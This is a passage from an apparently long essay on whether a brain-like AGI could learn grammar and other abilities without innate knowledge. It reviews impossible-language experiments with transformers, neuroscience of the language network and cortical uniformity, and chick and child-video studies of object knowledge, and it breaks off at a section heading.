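Futrell and Mahowald reject that standard because people may not meet it either. They cite an experiment by Musso and colleagues (2003) in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real language. This is a good reply to the claim that humans cannot learn such rules at all. But adults can work out an artificial rule by reasoning, so the experiment does not show that a child could acquire the same rule as part of a first language.

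Futrell and Mahowald think language models have soft biases, which make some languages easier to learn without ruling out the others. Some of these biases may be specific to language, and others may be useful in many tasks. They take the success of language models as evidence against the idea that the biases needed for language must be narrow and absolute, but not against innate biases in general. This conclusion is modest, so most of the disagreement about GPT-2 doesn't affect it.

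### Larger models and other designs

In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million parameters (adjustable connections), with Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on an altered language than on the matching control.

| Altered language | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
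|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Shuffle fixed by length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

In the largest model, the gaps for partial reversal and counting almost disappear. The random shuffle remains hard, as it must for any learner. Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammatical form. But size cannot fully explain the differences between models, because the smallest Qwen model has smaller gaps than a Llama model six times its size.

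More importantly, the Llama and Qwen models had already been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. To learn an altered version of English, they only had to learn how it differed from ordinary English, whereas a child learning a first language has no earlier language to build on. The results show that a pretrained model can adapt to strange rules, but not which languages it would have favoured before training.

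The design of the network also seems to matter. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) trained GPT-2 and a type of recurrent network on normal English, on reversed English, and on a language that puts "not" at the start of sentences with an even number of words and at the end of the others. On the BabyLM corpus of about 100 million words, GPT-2 ended with a loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) of 2.81 for normal English, 2.73 for the even-or-odd language and 3.54 for reversed English. The recurrent networks' losses differed much less between the languages.

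Wang and Ma trained each model only once and state that this rules out formal statistical conclusions. Results for reversed English also conflict between studies. It was slightly harder than English for GPT-2 to learn in Kallini and colleagues' study, easier in Ziv and colleagues' and much harder in Wang and Ma's. Until someone explains these differences, reversed English is poor evidence for either side.

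Researchers can also give a transformer a bias that it lacks. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026) first trained a billion-parameter model for 500 steps on artificial strings that contained no words and followed operations from Chomsky's Minimalist Program, including Merge. The model then trained for 25,000 steps on either normal or reversed web text, and it learned the normal text better. A model first trained on strings of interleaved brackets learned both about equally well. The Minimalist strings probably created the bias because their phrases always moved to the left, a pattern that reversal breaks.

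The model with this bias against reversed text was no better at judging English grammar than one without the extra training. It needed fewer examples to learn, but the brackets reduced the number by about as much. A language that placed markers by counting words was not harder than normal English under any starting condition. So a model can be biased against one impossible language without being better at judging English grammar or biased against another impossible language.

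### Who decides what is impossible

Kallini and colleagues acknowledge that linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language. Randomly shuffled English is a safe example, though it isn't informative. Reversed English is more doubtful, because reversing a sentence keeps each phrase in one piece and puts the object before the verb, as in Japanese. Ziv and colleagues accept that full reversal does not directly conflict with phrase structure, but they count it as impossible because it disrupts universal rules, such as those on what pronouns can refer to. A model that learns reversed English easily need not be a problem for someone who doubts that those rules are innate.

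The most direct test would be to raise children on an impossible language, but Kallini and Potts (2025) note in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* that this would be deeply unethical. Experiments with adults are brief, and the participants' own languages influence the results. Today's languages are also an imperfect guide, because migration and contact between peoples helped determine which ones survived.

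Leivada and colleagues also ask which learners a language is impossible for. Information locality matters to people because their memory for exact words fades quickly, so a word is less useful for predicting another that comes much later. Language models do not have that limit. A language that overloads human memory might therefore be impossible for people but not unnatural for a transformer.

The same researchers also tested whether probabilities reveal a model's knowledge of grammar. They took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the last two words in different ways. "Water cold" is ungrammatical, "cold tears" is grammatical but odd, and "cold laptops" is nonsensical. Low probability did not single out the ungrammatical endings. All eight models assigned lower probabilities to the nonsensical endings than to the ungrammatical ones, and seven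 assigned similar probabilities to the ungrammatical and merely odd endings.

This shows that we cannot tell from a sentence's low probability what is wrong with it. It does not show that the models are insensitive to grammar, since they clearly preferred the original sentences to the ungrammatical ones. Leivada and colleagues also tested models that had finished training, so we cannot infer from their results how easily a model would learn an impossible language.

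### A preference that most languages share

An experiment on word order avoids some of these problems because it uses a pattern observed in real languages. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". Across languages, adjectives tend to be closest to the noun, numerals further out and demonstratives such as "these" furthest away, on whichever side of the noun they appear. About 82% of the 576 languages in one survey follow this pattern. People also tend to follow it when they learn an artificial language whose examples never show how to order two modifiers.

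Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, gave transformers a similar task. They took 100 million tokens of English Wikipedia text and rewrote every phrase that combined two of these kinds of modifier, so that "these two dogs" became "these dogs" or "two dogs". They trained models of three sizes, five times each, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two possible orders in 150 test items. The models preferred the usual order 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

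The researchers checked one simple explanation, that models put a modifier near the noun if the two often occur together. It predicted the models' choices only 52% to 54% of the time. Another source of indirect evidence remained, because the filter did not count "the" as a modifier and so could leave phrases like "the two dogs" in the training text. A model that learned to treat "these" like "the" could have learned from such phrases that "these" comes before "two". This would not explain why the models also tended to put numerals before adjectives.

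People's preference is strongest when they combine a demonstrative with an adjective, but the models' was strongest with a demonstrative and a numeral, so the models and people may favour the same order for different reasons. The study also covers only English, and most languages that follow the pattern arrange their modifiers differently from English. Still, it is the best evidence here that a learner without innate grammar can come to favour something that human languages favour. Even a weak preference can matter, since transmission between generations can amplify it.

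### What would test the cortex

None of these experiments tests the cortex directly. Kallini and Potts describe transformers as having, in effect, perfect memory over long sequences of words, so transformers can easily keep track of a marker that is due four words later. A cortex that groups items into larger units and soon forgets the exact words might find the same rule difficult, even if it had no bias specific to language. So even if a transformer learns impossible languages easily, the cortex could still be a general learner.

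If a transformer struggled to learn every impossible language, that would show that a preference for human languages can arise without universal grammar, but children might still get theirs from universal grammar. Kallini and Potts suggest changing the models, for instance by reducing their memory, and checking whether their preferences become more like those of humans. Even if they did, researchers would need a separate argument that the altered model works like a brain.

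A brain-like AGI would hear human languages, and when the evidence is limited, its biases need to lead it to the rules that speakers follow. Failing to learn impossible languages is not a goal in itself for the designer. Experiments on people could help to show whether the cortex's own learning algorithm has the biases the system needs.

One such experiment would teach people the two marker rules described above, one based on phrases and one on counting, with equal distances and equally simple instructions. It would then teach the same kinds of rule using musical tones or sequences of actions. If people learned the phrase rule faster in every case, the bias would probably come from general learning. If they learned it faster only with words, nativists would have better evidence for a bias specific to language, although adults might have acquired it from years of speaking. Testing infants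 with a few minutes of artificial speech, as Saffran and colleagues did, would reduce that problem without depriving any child of a real language.

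## Whether the language areas of cortex are built differently

If part of the cortex had an innate grammar, or innate circuits suited only to grammar, the areas that handle language should differ from the rest of the cortex before a child has learned any language. Adults have areas that specialise in language, but researchers dispute whether those areas start out different or become different through use.

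### The adult language network

*The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes a set of areas that work together when people understand or produce language. In most people, the main areas are on the outer side of the left hemisphere, some in the frontal lobe and others along most of the temporal lobe's length.

Researchers can find this network in one person with a few minutes of functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood. The volunteer reads sentences and strings of invented words, such as "u bizby acworrily mape las pome". The areas that respond more to the sentences make up the network. They respond to speech, writing and signing, and they look similar in speakers of many languages.

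A map of 806 people's responses shows the same broad arrangement, though the areas differ in size, shape and exact position from person to person. When researchers rescanned one volunteer after about two years and another after about five, each person's map was nearly the same as before.

The network is also highly selective. It responds at least twice as strongly to language as to anything else tested. It does not respond to music, and it responds little or not at all to arithmetic, logic puzzles or computer code. People with brain damage mostly confined to these areas lose much of their language but can still do mathematics, reason and understand other people's intentions.

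The language network responds more strongly to language than to music or computer code, which also have nested structure, so it is not a general processor of nested structure. But this selectivity is weak evidence about how the network works, because two areas could run the same algorithm on different material. The finding is therefore compatible with the view that the cortex runs a single algorithm.

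The language network also has no separate area for grammar. Each of its areas responds both to the meanings of words and to how words combine. All of them respond more to "The flumpy blork was clooding in the meaves" than to a list of invented words. Recordings from electrodes inside the brain show the same mixture at a finer scale. Fedorenko and colleagues think this fits theories in which the rules for combining words depend heavily on the particular words, as in Goldberg's constructions. A nativist could still suppose that every part of the network performs Merge, but nobody has found a patch of cortex that performs only Merge.

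Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) reject this account entirely in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*. They call the method circular because it uses language to pick out the areas and then reports that those areas respond to language. The charge is only partly fair. Fedorenko and colleagues find the areas with one part of the data and measure them with another, and an area picked out by its response to sentences could still turn out to respond to music as well. The network also appears in scans of people at rest, as a group of areas whose activity rises and falls together.

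The critics have a stronger point about everyday conversation, which involves gestures, shared situations and much else that the test removes. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that following a story or understanding sarcasm draws on other networks, so part of the disagreement is about how broadly to define "language".

Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, looked for language areas across the whole brain in 772 adults. Besides the main language areas and their counterparts in the right hemisphere, they found ten more that responded to language but barely to a hard memory task. Together, all these areas make up about 3.5% of the brain's grey matter. Three of the ten are in the cerebellum, whose circuits are laid out very differently from those of the cortex, so a region apparently doesn't need one particular kind of circuit to become selective for language.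 But the memory task was the only comparison, so some of these areas may also respond to music or meaningful pictures.

### What reading shows about specialised areas

An area can have the same job and much the same location from person to person without being innate. People who learn to read develop the visual word form area, on the underside of the left hemisphere, which responds more strongly to written words than to other things they see. Evolution has had no chance to build an area for reading, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and for most of that time few people could read.

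The neuroscientist Zeynep Saygin and colleagues reported in 2016 on children they had scanned at age five and again at eight. Fourteen of the children could not read at five, and all of them had a word form area by eight. At five, that patch of cortex had responded no more to letters than to faces or made-up letters, although a neighbouring area already responded more strongly to faces. In eight other children who could read at five, the same patch already responded to letters, so the change came with reading rather than simply with age.

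To find out why the area develops where it does, the team used scans that trace bundles of nerve fibres. Eleven of the children who could not yet read had usable scans from age five. The team fitted a statistical model relating connections at five to responses to words at eight in ten of these children, then used it to predict the responses of the eleventh. On average, the predicted word form area was only 1.3 millimetres from the real one. A child's own connections at five predicted their responses to words at eight better than other children's responses at eight did.

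Compared with the neighbouring face area, the future word form area had stronger connections to parts of the left temporal and frontal lobes that probably include language areas. This suggests that reading develops there because that patch of cortex receives detailed visual input and is well connected to language areas, which makes it well suited to learning to link the two. The study was small, and nobody altered the connections to see whether the area would move, so it does not prove that the connections determine its location.

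Five-year-olds have seen plenty of writing even if they cannot read it, and that might have shaped their connections. In *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, Li, Osher and colleagues (2020) therefore scanned 40 sleeping newborns within about a week of birth and measured how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together. The future word form area was already more closely coupled to the future language areas than regions for faces or scenes were.

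Newborns cannot do reading tasks, so Li and colleagues had to estimate where each area would develop by overlaying maps from older people on the infants' brains. They also found no clear difference between the word form area and nearby areas for objects, unless they looked only at two classic parts of the language network. The rest of the word form area's specialization seems to come from experience. In *Connectivity of the Human Number Form Area Reveals Development*, a distinctive link between the word form area and Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, emerged only at age six, when children normally start learning to read.

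Reading therefore needs an innate contribution, but one that includes no letters or spelling rules. It belongs in the large-scale wiring row of the earlier table. The language network could have arisen in the same way, so its selectivity and consistent position in adults are not evidence for or against innate grammar. The position of the word form area seems to depend partly on the language areas, but what determines the position of the language areas remains open.

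### Language areas in infants

Some of the network's wiring is in place very early. *Functional connectivity of the superior temporal sulcus at term-equivalent age* reports that part of the temporal lobe involved in language is already clearly linked to the frontal lobe around the time a full-term baby is born. It also cites experiments in which speech activated the frontal lobe in full-term newborns and in infants about ten weeks short of full term.

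A brain can respond to speech without knowing grammar, however. *Functional reorganization of brain regions supporting artificial grammar learning* describes newborns who listened to an artificial language with a simple grammatical pattern. Their response to the pattern involved the front of the brain. Unlike infants of six to seven months, they showed no activation for it in the language areas further back. If those areas were ready to handle grammar at birth, one might expect them to respond in newborns too, although a nativist can reply that they need time to mature.

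The bias towards the left hemisphere also appears early. Ozernov-Palchik, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization*, scanned 273 children and 107 adults as they listened to stories. By age four, children's responses were as strongly biased towards the left hemisphere as adults'. The overall strength of the response and the links between areas took years longer to mature.

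A four-year-old has heard many millions of words, though. The bias toward the left hemisphere could have an innate basis without any innate grammar, for example if the left side were slightly better connected or slightly faster at processing sound.

The left hemisphere is not essential for language. After an early stroke, the language network can develop on the right with no noticeable effect on the person's language, and Fedorenko and colleagues cite the case of a child born without a left hemisphere. However, the matching areas on the right could have the same special design, which weakens this as evidence for a uniform cortex.

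Language responses in the visual cortex are harder to explain that way. In people blind from birth, areas at the back of the brain that normally process vision respond to language. One experiment that Fedorenko and colleagues cite found that these areas respond to syntactic movement, such as the fronting of question words. Evolution is unlikely to have put circuits for syntactic movement in the visual cortex. These responses do not prove that the areas carry out the grammatical processing, but they suggest that cortex normally used for something quite different can at least take part in it.

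### Ten computations for one cortex

The most direct challenge to cortical uniformity is *The atoms of neural computation* (Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, 2014). The paper notes that after nearly four decades of searching, neuroscientists still did not agree on whether the cortex repeats one standard circuit. Marcus and his colleagues suspect that it contains many different building blocks. A companion piece, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, lists ten computations that these blocks might perform.

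| Computation | What it involves | Where it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid perceptual classification | Recognising an object at a glance | Visual system |
| Complex pattern recognition | Recognising patterns spread over space and time | Sensory areas |
| Efficient coding | Representing an input with few active neurons | Sensory and other areas |
| Working memory | Holding information for a short time | Prefrontal cortex |
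| Decision making | Choosing between actions | Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia |
| Routing | Sending information where it is needed | Many cortical areas |
| Gain control | Adjusting how strongly neurons respond | Many cortical areas |
| Sequencing | Putting events in order | Language, motor and prefrontal areas |
| Transforming variables | For example, turning a seen position into a reach | Motor cortex and higher areas |
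| Variable binding | Attaching a value to a role | Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia, or higher areas |

Marcus and colleagues call the list a preliminary guess. The list alone doesn't show that the cortex is diverse, since one algorithm can include several operations. Each layer of a transformer, for instance, routes information between words and keeps its signals within a workable range. Refuting uniformity would require showing that some areas perform an operation that others could not learn.

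Variable binding matters most for language. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so a brain that recorded only which words were present could not tell them apart. It has to attach each animal to a role. One proposal represents roles and words as long lists of numbers, and uses a form of multiplication, written ⊗, to tie them together:

dog chases cat: (subject ⊗ dog) + (object ⊗ cat)

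cat chases dog: (subject ⊗ cat) + (object ⊗ dog)

The two sums differ, although they have the same four components. The same connections can tie any word to any role, so the brain would not need a separate circuit for each combination. In a rival proposal, activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex works like an address that specifies which other part the basal ganglia should read from or write to. Others suggest that the neurons for a role and its word fire in rhythm with each other. Marcus and colleagues do not claim to know which of these mechanisms, if any, the brain uses.

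In 2020 Byrnes went through all ten computations and argued that a single algorithm could handle them. He pictured the cortex as many small models, each predicting which other models or inputs will be active. Compatible models can combine, as "purple" and "jar" do to form "purple jar". His example for variable binding was "You jump". A model for "you" predicts a noun, a model for "jump" predicts a verb, and a third predicts that a noun followed by a verb will be that verb's subject. Together they form a model of the sentence.

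That works when there is only one noun. In "The dog chased the cat", the models for both animals predict a noun, and the brain must still track which noun has which role. The snapping together that Byrnes describes would have to keep track of roles even in combinations the person has never met. He did not explain how, and he admitted that he had not thought about the matter in any depth. He has since added a warning to the post that he wrote it early in his study of neuroscience, that it contains mistakes and confusions, and that he keeps it online only for historical interest. The reply is best read as a sketch of what a uniform account would have to explain.

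Language models are now better evidence against part of the challenge. In 2014, Marcus and colleagues wrote that artificial networks had made little progress in reasoning or understanding language, and they counted this against uniform designs. Today's models do both well, and they consist largely of one type of layer repeated many times. They can distinguish a dog chasing a cat from a cat chasing a dog, although no engineer gave them a separate module for grammatical roles. A uniform design can therefore learn to bind variables, whether or not the cortex has such a design.

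### A different setting or a different algorithm

Marcus and colleagues also cite anatomical evidence that cortical areas differ. Most of the cortex has six layers, but the motor cortex lacks a distinct fourth layer. The mix of inhibitory neurons in the primary visual cortex is quite unlike that in the prefrontal cortex. The main type of excitatory neuron can have, on average, up to 23 times as many spines (tiny bumps that receive signals) in the prefrontal cortex as in the primary visual cortex. Neurons in the frontal cortex are more likely to connect back to one another, and some of their synapses briefly strengthen with repeated use, whereas most cortical synapses weaken.

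These differences are real, but a large difference in behaviour can come from a small difference in design. Imagine a group of neurons that feeds a fraction *w* of its activity back to itself at each step, with no new input. After *n* steps, the remaining activity is

starting activity × *w*<sup>*n*</sup>

If *w* is 0.5, less than 1% of the activity is left after seven steps, and the group responds mainly to what is happening now. If *w* is 1, the activity persists, and the group acts as a simple memory. This might be how the stronger feedback in the frontal cortex makes activity last longer there than in sensory areas. Working memory would then be a setting of the common algorithm rather than a separate algorithm.

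One reasonable test of whether two areas run the same algorithm is what it would take to turn one into the other. If it takes only changes to a few numbers, such as the density of connections or the learning rate, the areas run the same algorithm with different settings. If one area needs an operation that the other lacks at any setting, such as a way to store and follow addresses, it makes more sense to speak of two algorithms. The test has to limit what counts as a setting. Otherwise a switch between two unrelated programs would also be a setting, and no discovery about the cortex could count against uniformity.

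By this standard, the spines look like a setting, since they differ in number. The missing layer is harder to classify because it may change the route signals take. Marcus and colleagues suggest that areas that look alike under a microscope could still follow different local wiring rules. To discover those rules, neuroscientists would have to trace individual connections.

They also mention evidence that human evolution changed the frontal lobe in particular. Gene activity patterns there became much more complex in the human line, and a small difference in how cells process one gene, GPR56, can affect how the cortex folds around Broca's area. But we can't tell from either finding what the cortex computes. Fedorenko and colleagues use "Broca's area" to mean a region that plans speech movements and lies outside the language network proper, so a change near it may have nothing to do with grammar.

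### The rewired ferrets

The best-known experiments supporting uniformity were done on ferrets. Mriganka Sur and collaborators rerouted signals from the eyes of young ferrets to the auditory cortex. As the animals grew, their auditory cortex developed many properties of visual cortex and could process what they saw. One would expect this if the two areas began with much the same learning algorithm and differed mainly in their input.

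Marcus and colleagues give several reasons not to conclude too much. The auditory cortex changed only partly, and the animals' vision through it had defects. The experimenters also relied on chemical signals, shared by visual and auditory areas, that guide growing nerve fibres. Above all, both areas are primary sensory areas, which might use the same method of pattern recognition even if the frontal cortex does not. As of 2014, Marcus and colleagues knew of no one who had successfully rerouted visual input to the prefrontal cortex.

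The ferret experiments therefore support uniformity among sensory areas but don't test the language areas. Evidence from blind people is more relevant, because their visual cortex has taken on language. The ideal experiment would also show that cortex which usually handles language could learn to process vision, and nobody has shown this.

A cortex with several algorithms could still learn from scratch, as Byrnes accepts, but an engineer would have to work out and reproduce each one.

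### How much grammar fits in a genome

A different argument against innate grammar starts from the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, so it can carry at most 2 bits of information:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 million bytes

The genome holds less than a gigabyte, which has to cover the rest of the body as well as the brain. The cortex has some 100 trillion synapses. Just marking each one as strong or weak would take 100 trillion bits, about 17,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes therefore cannot specify every synapse separately, and most of the detail must come from learning, chance or general rules of growth.

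But general rules can be very short. Marcus and colleagues describe how some neurons might carry a molecular tag that makes them connect to neurons with a matching tag, while similar-looking neurons with another tag adjust their connections through experience. Such a rule takes the same amount of DNA whether it applies to a thousand neurons or a billion.

A grammar could be short too. If a linguist needed 50 pages of 3,000 characters each to write out a rich universal grammar, at 8 bits a character, it would take up 1.2 million bits, or 0.02% of the genome's capacity. Merge alone would need far less. The genome therefore has room for either. The harder problem is that genes would have to build circuits that apply the rules, and connect those circuits to words the child has not yet learned.

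Genes can pass on only a limited amount of information, a constraint the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. They must therefore encode any innate brain wiring in compressed form. A compact grammar would fit within this limit as easily as a general learning rule, but a large store of separate facts about language, written into individual synapses, would not.

Engineers can use artificial networks to explore how much such compression can preserve. They can let a small network set the connections of a large one, so that, for example, 1,000 numbers determine a million connection strengths. If the large network performs well before seeing any data, a short set of instructions has given it a useful innate ability. This would be relevant to universal grammar only if the ability were grammatical and, as Dupre's definition of innateness requires, dedicated to language.

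## How much of a brain-like AGI's competence would be learned

If children can learn grammar without an innate version of it, it is tempting to conclude that a brain-like AGI could learn everything else in the same way. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Language was the strongest case for an innate, specialised mechanism in the human mind.
2. Language turns out to need no such mechanism.
3. Other abilities, for which the case was weaker, therefore need none either.
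4. A brain-like AGI could therefore learn nearly all of its competence with a general learning algorithm.

Language was the most discussed case of innateness, but not necessarily the most likely to be true. Biologists can control everything a young animal sees from the moment it hatches, while nobody can raise a child in silence to see what grammar appears. The evidence that some animal abilities are innate is therefore more direct than any evidence about grammar.

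The evidence also doesn't establish that language needs no special mechanism. A detailed universal grammar looks unlikely, but no general learner has yet mastered parasitic gaps from the input a child gets. Humans may still have an innate operation like Merge, or language areas that evolution adapted to handle deeper nesting.

Even if both claims were true, the conclusion about other abilities would follow only if those abilities resembled language in whatever makes language learnable. The psychologist Gary Marcus raises this problem for AI in general in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He argues that if a few built-in mechanisms are enough for one narrow group of tasks, they may well be enough for similar tasks, but we should expect less of them as the tasks become less similar.

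### Why language may be a poor guide

Languages adapt to the people who learn them, so even a child with only a slight bias will often guess right about grammar. A child with a slight bias about how objects fall gets no such help, because the physical world does not adapt to what infants find easy to predict. Biases that are good enough for grammar may therefore not be good enough for vision or movement.

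Evolution has also had far less time to prepare humans for language than for vision, which animals have used to find food and avoid obstacles for about 500 million years. Christiansen and Chater's main evolutionary argument against universal grammar was that languages change too quickly for genes to adapt to them. The same argument favours nativism about objects, because the way solid objects behave has not changed.

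Children also learn language from people who already speak it, so every sentence they hear is an example of the skill they are acquiring. Infants get no such examples when they learn to judge distances, but this difference matters less than it might seem because they can check many of their visual predictions themselves. An infant who expects a ball to roll out from behind a chair sees a moment later whether it does, and such opportunities arise all day.

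These differences show only that language can't settle whether other abilities are innate. Answering that question requires evidence from a domain that does not adapt to its learners, such as the perception of objects.

### Core knowledge

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposes that infants start with a few systems of core knowledge, each dealing with one basic aspect of the world. Marcus quotes an email in which she lists at least six. They cover objects and how they move, agents and their intentions, social beings and how they engage with each other, approximate number, the distances and directions used in navigation, and the shapes used in recognising things. Spelke doubts there are many more, because an infant with too many systems would struggle to work out which to use.

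*The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) describes core knowledge as children's "developmental start-up software". It notes that even very remote cultures share these abilities, which suggests they are somehow innate, but concedes that it is unclear how they arise in an individual mind.

Object permanence, the expectation that things still exist when out of sight, is a central example. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) traces the debate back to Jean Piaget, who concluded that infants lack it until they are eight or nine months old because younger ones do not search for hidden objects. Later experiments, which measured where infants look or used simpler reaching tasks, found signs of it within the first few months. But *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on newborn animals, points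 out that evidence from infants of this age is compatible with both early learning and unlearned abilities.

### Chicks in a world that breaks the rules

Chicks allow a cleaner test because they can walk soon after hatching and become attached to the first conspicuous object they see, which they try to stay near. Wood and colleagues hatched eight chicks in darkness and raised each one in a chamber that displayed a virtual room. For four days, the room contained one moving object and nothing that could hide it.

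In the tests, two screens rose from the floor of the virtual room. In the simpler version, the object moved behind one of them and stayed there for two minutes. In the harder version, one screen moved across to cover the object, then returned to its place with the object still behind it. The researchers collected more than 700 trials from each chick. During the first minute of hiding, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen in the simpler version, and seven did so in the harder one, although they had been raised without ever seeing one object hide another.

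Another experiment tried to teach chicks the opposite of object permanence. Four chicks grew up in a natural world, where an object that went behind a screen always came out from behind the same screen. For four others, it always came out from behind the other screen, as if it had teleported. These chicks saw thousands of such events and no normal ones. In tests, all four still spent more time near the screen where the object had disappeared, as the chicks from the natural world did.

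A modest prior cannot easily explain this. If each event favoured teleporting over continuous motion by only 2 to 1, a thousand independent events would multiply the odds by 2<sup>1000</sup>, a number with 302 digits. So perhaps chicks cannot represent teleporting at all, or the relevant part of the brain had already stopped learning, or what they had learned did not control where they went. Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and suggest that it becomes hard to change after a critical period. Among the places where a bias can sit, timing would then matter at least as much as initial content.

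The chicks may know something simpler than object permanence, such as the rule "go to the screen that hid the object", which would produce the same choices in all these tests. Other kinds of experience do affect them, since chicks raised with an object that visibly jumps from place to place later do worse on tests of object permanence. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks could recognise objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects, so chicks do not hatch able to recognise objects in every kind of image.

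### A transformer in the chicks' place

A chick that succeeds after very little experience could have innate knowledge, or the experience could contain more information than it seems to. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) investigated this in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* by training transformers on a simulation of what chicks had seen.

The chicks came from an earlier experiment by Justin Wood. Each spent its first week with one virtual object, which it saw only from a 60° range of viewpoints. In its second week, it had to tell this object from an unfamiliar one, both from the familiar range of viewpoints and from 11 new ones. The task was hard because two views of the same object could differ more than views of two different objects from the same angle. The chicks still recognised their object from all the new viewpoints.

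Pandey and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chamber. For each of the four conditions in which chicks had grown up, they recorded 80,000 images from an agent moving through it. They used these images to train vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and process them as a sequence. The networks were trained to represent images similarly if they occurred within 300 milliseconds of each other and differently otherwise. An object usually stays in view for longer than that, so a network can learn without labels which views show the same object.

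The researchers then stopped training the network and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations to tell the two objects apart. When the classifier was trained on examples from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges and tested on the remaining one, the transformers did at least as well as the chicks. With examples from only one range, they did about as well as the chicks. The transformers had no built-in knowledge of objects or space, and untrained networks did worst, so they must have learned much of what they needed from the simulated experience.

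The comparison favours the transformers, because the classifier learned from labelled images of both objects. The chicks had no labels and saw the unfamiliar object only in the tests. With a classifier that used no labels, the model scored above chance, which is a weaker result.

The amounts of data are also hard to match. Training used each of the 80,000 images 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn visual system processes about 430,000 images in its first day, or roughly 3 million in a week at that rate. By that estimate, the transformers needed more presentations than the chicks, but not thousands of times more.

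Convolutional networks, whose design reflects the spatial layout of images, beat these transformers by 7.3% after the same training. This bias towards spatial structure probably helped, but it was not necessary, since the transformers learned the task without it.

Artificial agents that have to act as well as see have done less well. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning with internal rewards in virtual copies of the chicks' chambers. Like chicks, the agents came to prefer what they had grown up with, but they were much worse than newborn chicks at recognising objects.

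### Learning before birth and below the cortex

An animal that succeeds the first time it sees an object may have learned something before it was born or hatched. Waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina before the eyes open. Each wave is a connected patch that follows a continuous path, so in some ways it resembles a moving object.

In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated retinal waves, with settings based on chicks. The networks developed three features of newborn visual systems: early layers became sensitive to edges, later layers became sensitive to shapes, and units in later layers responded to larger areas of the image. None of these features developed when the researchers scrambled the order of the images.

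A general learner could therefore produce some of the structure that newborns have, but that doesn't prove newborns get it by learning. Marcus cites evidence that the basic structure of the newborn brain develops even when synapses transmit no signals, so at least part of it must come from something other than learning. The transformers' training also didn't include a test of object permanence.

Retinal waves are an innate contribution, since the animal produces them without outside input. What the animal learns from them counts as learned under Carruthers's definition but may count as innate under Elman's. An engineer could similarly train a system on artificial data before it encounters the world, as Yang and colleagues did when they trained a model on brackets before English.

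The chick experiments also don't show which part of the brain produces the expectation that hidden objects persist. Byrnes's hypothesis allows any amount of innate behaviour, as long as circuits outside the Learning Subsystem produce it. According to *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the brainstem has its own circuits for processing visual information and controlling movement. One of them aligns maps of sight, sound and eye movements so that an animal looks straight at a flash or a noise.

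Similar circuits might send a chick towards the place where an object disappeared. In that case, the pallium, a bird's counterpart to the cortex, could still start out with no knowledge of objects. To find out, researchers would have to record from parts of a chick's brain, or disable them, during these tests. Until they do, the results strongly support a rigid bias in chicks but are only weak evidence against a cortex that learns from scratch.

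### Learning from what children see

In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 868 hours of video, about three months of waking life, filmed from the viewpoint of 34 young children. Each network receives one frame and 10% of another from less than half a second later, and has to predict the rest of the later frame. Since the first frame already shows what everything looks like, the visible patches of the later one are mainly useful for showing how things have moved.

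The researchers query the trained network by changing its input and comparing its predictions. To find an object's boundaries, for example, they shift a small patch of it and check which other parts of the predicted image move too. With methods like this, the network judged which of two points was further away with more than 90% accuracy, and was close to 100% accurate on most questions about what happens when a hand moves one or two objects. A network trained on only 132 hours from a single child, or about 13 days of waking life at ten hours a day, did about as well on most tasks.

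The study also shows that a design can be capable of learning an ability without being data-efficient enough to learn it from a child's experience. V-JEPA2, a rival video model, scored close to 100% on the questions about moving objects after its standard training, but not when it learned only from the children's video. Aw and colleagues' network, which has a different design, did learn the ability from that video. It did substantially worse when they hid equal shares of both frames instead of most of the later one, so the setup of the prediction task mattered.

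The researchers call their approach "architectural nativism". The network learns all its connection strengths, but its architecture, its learning algorithm and the short programs for extracting information from the network are fixed in advance. This builds in much less than Spelke's core knowledge, because the network starts without any concept of an object. But the researchers wrote the program for finding objects, and it assumes that the parts of an object move together. They suggest that evolution might have built similar programs into the brain, or that children might learn them. The study did not test object permanence, which requires memory of more than two frames, so it does not explain the clearest finding from the chicks.

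### What AI researchers would build in

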